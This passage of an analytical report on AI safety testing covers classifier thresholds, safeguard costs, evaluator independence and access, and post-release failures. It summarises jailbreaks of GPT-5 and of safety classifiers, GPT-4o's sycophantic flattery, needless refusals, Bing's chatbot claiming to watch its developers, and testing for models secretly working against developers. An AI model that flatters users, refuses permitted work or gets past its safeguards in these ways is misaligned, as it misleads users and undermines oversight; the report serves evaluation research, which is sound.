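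Another reply is to bring in new testers. After the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage system, and paid red-teamers sent it 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Expert testers outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort. Relying on the paid programme alone would have led Anthropic to overestimate the system's strength. CAISI likewise argues that security evaluations have to keep changing.

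Familiar testers are useful too. OpenAI returns to the same private red-teaming companies because they already know its rules and models. Familiar testers are probably better at finding deep faults in a known design, while new testers are probably better at finding faults that everyone else has stopped looking for.

### The threshold of a safety classifier

A safety classifier usually scores each request or answer on how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks anything above a threshold. Some harmless requests score higher than some harmful ones, so no threshold separates them perfectly. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

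A hypothetical service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At one setting, its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it catches 99% but wrongly blocks 5%.

| | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 99 |
| Harmful requests missed | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless requests blocked | about 100,000 | about 500,000 |
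| Harmless requests blocked for each harmful one caught | about 1,050 | about 5,050 |

There are so many false positives because nearly all the requests are harmless, and even 1% of 10 million is 100,000. The averages in the last row understate the drawback of the stricter setting. It catches only four more harmful requests but blocks 400,000 more harmless ones, or 100,000 for each additional catch.

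Developers seldom publish both sides of this trade-off. OpenAI reports that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the cases in a difficult biology test set and 80.6% in a cybersecurity one, but it doesn't give false positive rates with those figures. Readers therefore can't tell whether the biology monitor is better or worse than the looser setting in the table.

### What safeguards have cost

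The original *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. Cunningham and colleagues set out to reduce both increases, and they report both alongside a measure of security.

| System | Share of customer requests refused | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per million test queries |
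|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 0.073% | 100 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 0.038% | 150 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 0.036% | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Final version | 0.050% | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier was more secure but cost 50% more to run. The two-stage system was far cheaper. Most of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software, which cut the cost of the main classifier to about a third. Putting a small, cheap classifier in front of it reduced the cost further. When the small classifier flags an exchange, the system passes it to the larger one instead of refusing. The small classifier can therefore have a low threshold for flagging without annoying customers, and the larger one checks only about 10% of the traffic.

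The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the main model already computes while writing its answer. In a worked example in the paper, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word), whereas even a small separate model needs about 8 billion. The probe passes 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The older system added 23.7% to the cost of running a model in 2025. Based on that figure, the final version would add less than 1%.

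Most of the fall in refusals came before the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% of 2025, but their own last-generation system refused only 0.073%. The 2025 figure also comes from just 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The final version refuses slightly more than the two systems before it. Its security score rests on a single vulnerability found in about 198,000 attempts, so the saving in computing is much better established than the final improvement in security.

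Anthropic accepted a far higher rate of false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, sending almost all biology questions to a less capable model instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company believed Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Anthropic could have waited to release it until it had a more precise classifier, but that would have delayed access by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology.

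On August 7 Anthropic introduced a new classifier that redirected about 85% fewer biology requests in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained it. People could now ask Fable 5 about their lab results or symptoms with far fewer interruptions. The model still redirected questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

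Anthropic does not give the starting rate for the 85% reduction. It also does not say how many harmful requests were missed before or after the change, only that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research. The classifier may have become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, or Anthropic may have moved the threshold and accepted more risk. Anthropic describes a better classifier, and the retraining makes that plausible, but only figures for missed harmful requests would show how much of the reduction came from each.

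OpenAI's biology tests show both kinds of change. They measure the model's trained refusals without classifiers, and many of the questions come from red-teaming, so the rates differ from what ordinary customers see.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe response to severe requests | 90.0% | 96.1% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| Safe response to dual-use requests | 92.1% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 91.1% |
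| No needless refusal of harmless requests | 84.8% | 69.6% | 91.7% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was safer than GPT-5.2 but refused twice as many harmless requests. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, needless refusals fell from 30.4% to 1.1%, while unsafe responses to the most severe requests rose from 3.9% to 5.7%. But GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 on all three measures, and OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra is both safer than GPT-5.6 Sol and less prone to needless refusals. Better training can therefore reduce both kinds of error at once, though the developer still has to decide how much to prioritize reducing each.

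OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards stricter, and they block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. When the safeguards block legitimate work, customers can retry it on a less capable model. Some of the new checks also pause an answer while a second system examines it, but OpenAI does not report how long the pauses last.

### Choosing a setting

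In the invented service, a test can show that catching four more harmful requests means blocking 400,000 more harmless ones. Whether to do so depends on how harmful a missed request is compared with a needless block. If each needless block wastes a dollar's worth of time, the stricter setting costs 400,000 dollars, so it is worth having if a missed request does more than 100,000 dollars of harm on average.

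For biological weapons, that average depends almost entirely on the very small probability that a missed request leads to a disaster. If one missed request in a million led to a disaster costing a trillion dollars, the average harm would be a million dollars and the stricter setting would clearly be better. At one in 100 million, the average would be 10,000 dollars and the looser setting would be better. No test of a classifier measures that probability. The example also assumes 100 harmful requests, but no real developer knows the actual number. If there were only 10, the stricter setting would block a million harmless requests for each additional harmful one it caught.

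Harmful requests that get through differ in how much they help an attacker. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%, so an attacker using either one would have had a much weaker model. The CyberGym jailbreak barely reduced the model's ability. Needless blocks also differ in how much harm they do. A student can look the answer up elsewhere, but a vaccine researcher may lose the use of the best available tool. The people harmed by needless blocks are also not the ones a biological attack would kill, and adding up all the harms in dollars hides that.

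Developers settle such questions by judgement. Anthropic chose the very broad biology classifier because it thought misuse could be catastrophic. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and concluded that wide access to dual-use cyber abilities would help defenders more than attackers. Two companies could hold these views with identical classifier results, and a critic of either would have to argue about weapons, attackers and defenders more than about test scores.

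A developer can set different thresholds for different users. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research gives vetted organisations help that it blocks for the public, and Anthropic has a similar programme for life scientists. If the vetting works, these users make fewer harmful requests and needless blocks do more damage, and both are reasons for a looser threshold. But an attacker approved by mistake gets the version with weaker protections.

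## Supporting public trust

Trust is people's willingness to rely on a company and its models, while trustworthiness is whether the company and its models deserve it. Advertising can raise trust without making anything more trustworthy, so testing has to do more than reassure people. It supports trust in the right way only if people would trust a model less after a bad result.

Most people can't check a model themselves. Miriam Vogel, who runs EqualAI, told Axios that people mostly encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and news organisations that use models built by others. The public depends on what testers and developers publish, and on someone acting when the results are bad.

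### What a passed test is worth

Passing a safety test can raise trust only if failing it would have lowered trust. Suppose an outsider thinks a model's safeguards are as likely to be adequate as inadequate, and a thorough test passes 90% of models with adequate safeguards and 20% of models with inadequate ones. Out of 100 models of each kind, 90 adequate and 20 inadequate ones would pass. After a pass, the outsider should put the chance that the safeguards are adequate at 90 in 110, or 82%. After a failure, the chance is 10 in 90, or 11%.

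Other ways of testing and reporting make a pass worth less:

| Invented case | Adequate models reported as passing | Inadequate models reported as passing | Chance of adequate safeguards after a reported pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough test, every result published | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Rushed test, every result published | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Ten thorough tests, developer publishes a pass and hides the failures | nearly 100% | 89% | 53% |
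| Developer reports a pass whatever happens | 100% | 100% | 50% |

In the third case, an inadequate model has an 80% chance of failing each of ten tests. If the tests are independent, it passes at least one about 89% of the time, which gives the developer a pass to publish.

Evaluations support public trust under four conditions. Testers need enough access and time, or too many inadequate models pass. They need to be independent, so that reporting a failure doesn't hurt them. Somebody has to publish the bad results along with the good ones. Finally, a failure needs consequences. If the model is sold anyway, customers can read the report and avoid it, but other people could still be victims of an attack planned with it.

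### Independence

UK AISI argued in 2024 that outside tests are legitimate because the tester has no conflict of interest, including in choosing which risks to examine. Private groups only partly meet that standard. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the group takes no payment for its evaluations, but developers have given it access to models and let it use them for free, and it also relies on this for its research. Of the nine evaluations it lists between March 2023 and April 2025, seven were partnerships with the developer. The other two covered models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download.

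Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in July 2026 that testers have to stay on the companies' "good side" because the companies give access voluntarily. He attributed short test periods and limited access to that dependence. It can damage trust even if no tester softens a report, because outsiders can't see whether one did.

Government institutes don't need the developers' support in the same way, but they have aims besides safety. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* notes that this made five developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had signed earlier. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes CAISI as the industry's main point of contact in the US government. The agreements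 are also meant to inform the government about international competition in AI. A sceptic has reason to wonder whether an institute that assists American developers also tests their models fairly, though it might.

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, covertly tested the safeguards of four chatbots already on the market. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that the GAO later published its findings with the companies' replies. An auditor who works this way doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill, but can test only the public product, and only after release.

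In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by four outside groups. According to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the groups can get access to versions of a model from different points in training, source code, training data, monitoring systems, and conversations with the engineers, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the existing safeguards would detect this. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though OpenAI says it will publish the findings.

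This is much better access than most testers have had, but OpenAI chose the testers and can presumably choose others next time. Access this deep may require a close relationship with the developer, so public reporting is especially important. It lets readers at least check whether the reports ever contain anything the company would rather not have published.

### Access and time

UK AISI's essay of 2024 gives a yardstick for how long a test takes. AISI sorted its work into three tiers:

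- Light tests are automated. They run within a few days, but checking and reporting the results brings the total to one or two weeks.
- Standard tests add attacks and prompts that people develop for the particular model, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests include full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of human participants, and can take several weeks.

AISI advised against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Yet some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. On AISI's schedule, that is enough time to run the light tests but not to check them properly. Researchers also often share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reach its usage limit, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have.

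Some testers get more time. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its release, long enough to find a fault and examine the corrected version. AISI prepares for short windows by designing its tests and drafting the form of its report before the model arrives. It has also considered doing most of the work on an earlier, similar model, although how similar the two must be is an open question.

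Better tests are also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious, unpublished flaws. To do this responsibly, Canal's team would have to buy the flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. One leading developer suggested that its model could search for new flaws on the open internet instead, which was concerning given what happened to Hugging Face that month.

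Evaluators' access to models without safeguards has improved. AISI asked for this access in 2024, along with the ability to train a model further and regular discussions with the developer's staff. By May 2026, according to NIST, developers frequently gave CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

### The dispute over British access

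*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI can't compel any company to share a model. This became a practical problem in early September 2026, when AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged to a parliamentary committee that AISI had not received Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said this was because the model was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*.

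On September 24 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official defended the request, saying that "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

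The request was well documented, but its effect was less clear. On September 22, two days before the report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, asked both companies to confirm that AISI would not get the new models, but neither had replied by publication. The refusal of Mythos 5.1 is certain, but only unconfirmed reports indicate that the companies withheld the September 22 models.

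The US government dropped the request 17 days after it was first reported, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. AISI helped test the model behind Mythos 5.2 in November, so its working relationship with Anthropic survived. But the US government had been able to interrupt the tests with a request, though it owned neither the tests nor the models, and nothing in British law prevents it from doing so again.

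### Publishing the results

AISI recently published a result that a company would not choose to advertise. In the test, published on December 1, OpenAI's models attacked Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

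AISI also published the test's weaknesses. It had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network while the models attacked it. A configuration mistake had also given the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Readers can therefore judge how well the result applies to a real company. But the report only appeared two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release.

Other results stay with the people who commissioned or received them. CAISI's announcement in May gave the number of its evaluations but none of the findings, and its agreements allow testing in classified environments. Secrecy is reasonable for details that would help an attacker, but citizens can hardly base trust on tests whose results they don't know. Developers also have discretion over what they pass on. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a collection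 of developers' answers about their safety practices, that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant", which leaves the company to decide what is relevant.

Even the rules of a test can be secret. On August 3, the White House announced that it had finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. Until it is published, outsiders who hear that a model "passed" under it can't tell what the model had to do.

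### Legal duties and the consequences of failing

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the most capable general-purpose models for "systemic risks" and gives the EU's AI Office a mandate to evaluate them too, as the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) explains. A legal duty to test is a stronger basis for trust than a company's promise, but it doesn't by itself guarantee an independent tester or a published report.

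In 2025, California passed a disclosure law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

At the federal level, the main commitments are voluntary. In late September, several leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. The task force he set up on October 4 has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology.

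The task force has focused first on what happens after something goes wrong. On October 9 it said developers must report security incidents involving their models, though a week later MeriTalk still described mandatory reporting as under consideration. The task force's head, Jay Clayton, said a company is responsible if its product breaks into a website. That responsibility gives developers a reason to test carefully, but it doesn't require anyone to hold back a model that fails.

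OpenAI's safety and security committee can delay a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had formally asked for delays twice and that its requests for more information had caused other delays. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants OpenAI's nonprofit parent to control the business more firmly, welcomed this but noted that the dates and reasons are largely unknown. Partly because of the Hugging Face breach, it also doubts that the nonprofit oversees the company as independently as it should.

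The committee's delays and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra show that a bad result can have consequences even when no law requires them. But the public learned of the delays only through a trial. People who didn't know about them could not count them in OpenAI's favour, so the company lost some trust it may have deserved.

### What the public wants

The polls that campaigners quote show strong support for safety rules, which is not quite the same as support for tests before release. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He adds that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

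Wiblin gives neither the samples nor the exact questions. Some respondents may have taken "safety rules" to mean testing, and others limits on deepfakes or protection of personal data. The figures make it plausible that most Americans would support compulsory testing, but don't show how many would accept a six-month delay for it, or who they would want to do the tests.

People can also want tests without trusting the results. UK AISI's essay claims that independent evaluation supports public confidence, but it cites no experiment in which seeing test results changed people's minds. Researchers could run one fairly easily by giving randomly chosen groups a good result, a bad result or none, varying whether the developer or an outsider had done the test, and then asking how much people trusted the model. If a good result raised trust and a bad one didn't lower it, the tests would serve as advertising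 for the model.

### Tests as false assurance

In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, concluded that evaluations alone cannot establish that a model is safe for people in real conditions. It had reviewed the research and interviewed 16 experts from developers, testing companies, universities and civil society. Unlike aircraft engineers, AI testers had no well-developed theory to show that a laboratory result would hold elsewhere.

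The institute also complained about incentives. Companies could choose which evaluations to run, or train a model on the test questions. Some interviewees said that results did not always change a company's practice or its decision to release a model. The institute found that existing tests seemed to meet corporate needs or academic curiosity more than the needs of the public or regulators.

Some of this is out of date, since government testers now see unreleased models from several large developers, and the decisions on GPT-6.1 Astra and Mythos Preview show that results can affect releases. The worry about incentives remains more relevant. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes developers as still doing much of the testing themselves. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that there is "a crisis in benchmarking", because if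 every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark.

Some of the criticism comes from developers. Business Standard reports that Anthropic, in a November 13 paper, criticized safety tests that rely on single prompts and refusal rates. A model may respond properly to the first request but give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context. A system card could therefore accurately report a 99% refusal rate on single prompts and still leave readers too confident in the model's safety.

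In the table of invented tests, someone who mistakes a rushed test for a thorough one will put the chance of adequate safeguards at 82% when the evidence supports only 56%. The rushed test is still worth doing, since 56% is better than 50%. But a company that wants to sell its model has little reason to correct the mistake.

Evaluators reply that they never offered an assurance of safety. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe, and it described a test as a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) likewise presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model. AISI also thinks outside evaluations encourage companies to work harder on safety. If so, testing can make a model more trustworthy even if the public never reads the report.

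This reply largely clears the testers, whose own reports tend to be careful, but it doesn't address how companies and newspapers summarise those reports. Misreading can exaggerate danger as well as safety. After the Zero Energy result, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that it did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. A frightening result can also be good publicity, because a model that breaks into hardened networks appeals to companies that pay people to find weaknesses in theirs.

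One proposal is to certify testers, which doesn't require anyone to certify that a model is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommended certification schemes, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that Britain's national accreditation body could approve testing companies that meet requirements AISI helps to write. They cite a government estimate that the British market for AI assurance could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. In a market of that size, many testers will depend on the companies they test for income. Certification would show that these testers are competent, but to report failures freely they would also need contracts that let them publish bad results without the developer's permission.

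## The objection from failures after release

Critics of safety testing often argue from what happens afterwards. A developer tests a model, reports good results and releases it, and within days somebody jailbreaks it or it behaves in ways the developer never intended. The critics' conclusion comes in three strengths:

- **Tests before release are worthless.** A pass tells nobody whether the model will be safe in use.
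- **Tests mislead.** A pass makes people more confident than the evidence justifies, so they take risks they would otherwise avoid.
- **Tests are insufficient.** A pass is real evidence, but the public needs other protections as well.

Hardly anyone disputes that tests are insufficient. In spring 2025, OpenAI admitted of its own tests, "Our evals won't catch everything." After researchers at the security company Tenable got past GPT-5's safeguards that August, Tenable vice president Tomer Avni concluded only that even the most advanced AI "is not foolproof", according to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 tricked into providing instructions to make incendiary device* (2025). Ante Gojsalic, chief technology officer of the AI red-teaming company SPLX, came closer to claiming that tests mislead. He suggested in CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025) that OpenAI and Microsoft had probably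 run a narrow set of tests that were "not industry relevant".

None of them called testing worthless. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. A safety test is meant to show that a model is safe.
2. Models that passed their tests have failed within days of release.
3. A test whose pass does not predict safety tells us nothing.

Evaluators reject the first premise. UK AISI and others have long denied that their tests certify anything. But developers sometimes claim, based on tests, that a model is safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) claims that with the biological safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm via the pathways described in our threat model", and critics can fairly hold the company to that claim.

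The second premise is true of some models, but it groups together very different failures. In some cases a tested safeguard failed, while in others the developer overrode a warning, published no tests, or never tested the model under the conditions in which it failed. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 raises the same question about a newer model. The third premise treats a pass that predicts safety imperfectly as if it did not predict it at all.

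### A tested safeguard gives way: GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after more than 400 outside testers and experts had spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming it. (CyberScoop quotes the system card as saying 9,000 hours, but the current version says 5,000.) At least three groups claimed to have jailbroken the model within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. Two of them, Tenable and the security company NeuralTrust, said it had given them instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three or four messages.

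This is a good case for the critics, because OpenAI had tested for jailbreaks specifically. One of its tests was StrongReject, an academic benchmark that adds known jailbreaks to forbidden requests. GPT-5 is a family of models, and the slower "thinking" model responded safely at least 99.5% of the time in all four categories that OpenAI reports. The faster main model did worse. On requests about violence, it failed about one time in 19 (94.8% safe) against attacks that were already public. The press reports don't make clear which model the three groups attacked. If it was the faster one, the published score had already shown a weakness.

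In the card, Microsoft's red team, which used more than 70 experts and almost a million automated conversations, reported that the thinking model was highly resistant to generic attacks in a single message. The team warned that tailored attacks over several turns "may occasionally succeed", though they would take a lot of effort and mostly produce moderately harmful answers. It was right about the kind of attack but seems to have overestimated the effort required. Three or four messages is not many, even allowing for the time the attackers had spent developing their methods. CyberScoop reports that NeuralTrust's technique dated from June, two months before the release, so OpenAI's testers had time to try it.

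Most of the detailed safeguard testing in the card concerned biological weapons. In this area, GPT-5 had both its trained refusals and a monitor that checked the thinking model's conversations and could block an answer. OpenAI hired 19 red-teamers with doctorates in biology, who reported 46 potential jailbreaks in about 380 hours. Only three of the reports contained information that OpenAI considered practically useful for a weapon, and the monitor would have blocked those. On a platform run by the testing company Gray Swan, attackers made 28,367 attempts and submitted 277 successful jailbreaks, or just under 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that the monitor would have stopped 58 and that the other two were grading errors.

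The press reports describe no breach of these biological protections, and a Molotov cocktail is a simple device whose design is no secret, so the published jailbreaks are poor evidence that GPT-5 could help someone cause a catastrophe. The system card contains better evidence against OpenAI's claim that users "cannot" cause severe harm. In a test before release, UK AISI found a jailbreak that got past every layer of the biological defences, and OpenAI was still patching it when it published the card. Even if OpenAI would have banned an ordinary attacker first, its claim then depends on catching attackers in time.

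The card provides weaker assurance about violence in general. OpenAI had 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement try to plan attacks with GPT-5 and an older model, o3, without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time. This shows an improvement over o3, but a safer model can still give out instructions for an incendiary device.

SPLX's results look much worse than OpenAI's. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on GPT-5 without any safety instructions, and the model scored 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety. With a basic set of instructions, those scores rose to 43.4% and 57.1%, according to SC Media. SPLX also used different attacks and its own scoring, so its 13.6% and OpenAI's 99.5% can both be accurate. SPLX has a commercial reason to find weaknesses, and OpenAI has one to find strengths. Still, a company that planned to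 build a customer service chatbot on GPT-5 and read only the benchmark scores would have been badly misinformed. The claim that tests mislead is fair in this respect, and OpenAI partly concedes it in the card, where it describes its standard test of forbidden requests as no longer useful for measuring progress because its recent models score almost perfectly.

### A warning overridden: GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24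 hours.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what happened before the update launched. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users in a trial liked the update. But some of the experts who spent time with the model felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update despite these impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

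The warning that OpenAI is usually said to have ignored was vague. The experts were more worried about changes in tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not asked them to look for. None of its deployment tests measured sycophancy either, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, and this model caused problems for ordinary ones. The failure was therefore due to a gap in the tests as well as to the decision to launch.

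It also shows that a good test result can do harm. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI used the same kind of rating to judge the trial. A model trained on such ratings will probably be rated well, even if users like it because it flatters them. The trial was therefore a poor check for this fault, yet its favourable result helped to outweigh the experts' correct impression, which OpenAI might otherwise have taken more seriously.

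Afterwards, OpenAI made behaviour problems of this kind a reason to block a launch and added tests for sycophancy. In tests before GPT-5's release, on a fixed set of conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, a reduction of 64%. In an early measurement on real traffic, OpenAI found that sycophancy had fallen by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The test predicted the change in actual use quite well, which suggests that tests before release have some value. The evidence is limited because OpenAI made both measurements itself and had used sycophancy scores as a reward in training.

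Microsoft's red team reported before GPT-5's release that the thinking model could be better at recognising and responding to some people in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI had seen similar results with earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-5 system card*, the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to ChatGPT's default model, launched on October 3, and cut inadequate responses by 65–80%. Microsoft had tested a different model, so the two may not have had exactly the same fault, but testers had pointed to the problem eight weeks before the update.

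### Little published testing: Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grok 4 on the night of July 9, 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reports that Grok's account on the social network X had posted antisemitic messages the day before the launch. According to Willison (2025), a postmortem on the Grok account attributed the messages to instructions given to the model, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

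The posts came before the launch of Grok 4, although people often mention the two together. They were therefore not a failure of Grok 4 and can't show whether tests of it were any good. If the postmortem is right, they were caused by a change to the instructions of a product already in use. Developers can make such changes in minutes, and outsiders don't know what tests, if any, xAI ran on this one. Willison also cites the programmer Ian Bicking, who argued that a small change of instructions would not push other companies' models so far. If he is right, the model's underlying safety training was weak, and a test with hostile instructions could have revealed that.

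xAI published no safety results when it released Grok 4. Fortune (2025) notes that this was also true of earlier Grok models, and that Google and OpenAI had been criticised for releasing models before their system cards. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called the launch "reckless" in a post quoted by Futurism. Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could easily confirm that xAI had not published a report.

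xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, six weeks after the launch. It describes a model that should have had a published safety report from the start. On a test of practical virology, the version of Grok 4 on the web scored 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. xAI had added filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. It also reports that Grok 4 answered almost none of several thousand harmful requests, and at most 1% when testers added jailbreaks.

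Microsoft, which offers Grok 4 to its cloud customers, found in its own evaluations that the model was less aligned than others it had tested and sold in the same way, and that it scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. These results may be worse than xAI's because xAI's low figures depend heavily on instructions that tell the model what to refuse, and Microsoft may have tested without them. Microsoft's results are some evidence that tests can distinguish weaker safeguards from stronger ones, although the page where it reports them gives no scores.

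xAI now publishes safety documents, so the complaint that it publishes nothing is out of date. It released a card with Grok 4.1 in November 2025, and in December a safety framework that it says complies with California's disclosure law. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. In the card for Grok 4.6, xAI specifies that the results come from the final version of the model unless it states otherwise, which removes a common doubt about which version such reports describe.

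A published test can still be a poor one. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reuses an earlier refusal test made up of single requests, a format Anthropic has since criticised. That test would have missed the published attacks on GPT-5, which took several messages.

### Conditions nobody had tested: Bing's chatbot

The oldest of these cases is from February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. The chatbot soon told a reporter from The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. According to *Bing Unbound*, it also declared its love for a reporter from The New York Times and told him that he and his wife didn't love each other.

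Microsoft had tested the system before this. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the company began studying GPT-4, the model behind the chatbot, in the late summer of 2022, and worked with OpenAI to see what harm the model could do without safeguards. A team of experts then red-teamed the Bing product over numerous rounds. Other testers looked for shortcomings in its features without acting as attackers.

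After a week of public use, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that the chatbot could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. It seemed to lose track of which question it was answering, and it sometimes copied the user's tone. Some people had chatted for two hours, using the search tool for entertainment, which Microsoft "didn't fully envision". The company soon limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day. A second post under the same title said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

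Classifying this case requires an inference, because Microsoft wrote that it learned about the trouble with very long chats during the preview but did not say how long its testers' conversations had been. The testers may have tried a few long ones without seeing anything odd. Either way, Microsoft had not tested long conversations well enough to know what happened in them, and doing so would have required patience more than new techniques.

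The preview was also a useful test. Microsoft had put people on a waiting list so that it could fix problems before a wider release, and it argued that developing such a product "can't be done solely in the lab". The preview was a reasonable way to discover a fault that mostly embarrassed Microsoft and unsettled some users, but it would have been a terrible way to discover that the chatbot could help make a pathogen.

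### Which failures count against testing

| Failure | What happened in testing | What it counts against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 jailbreaks | High scores against known attacks, with a warning about tailored ones | The tests' power to predict new attacks |
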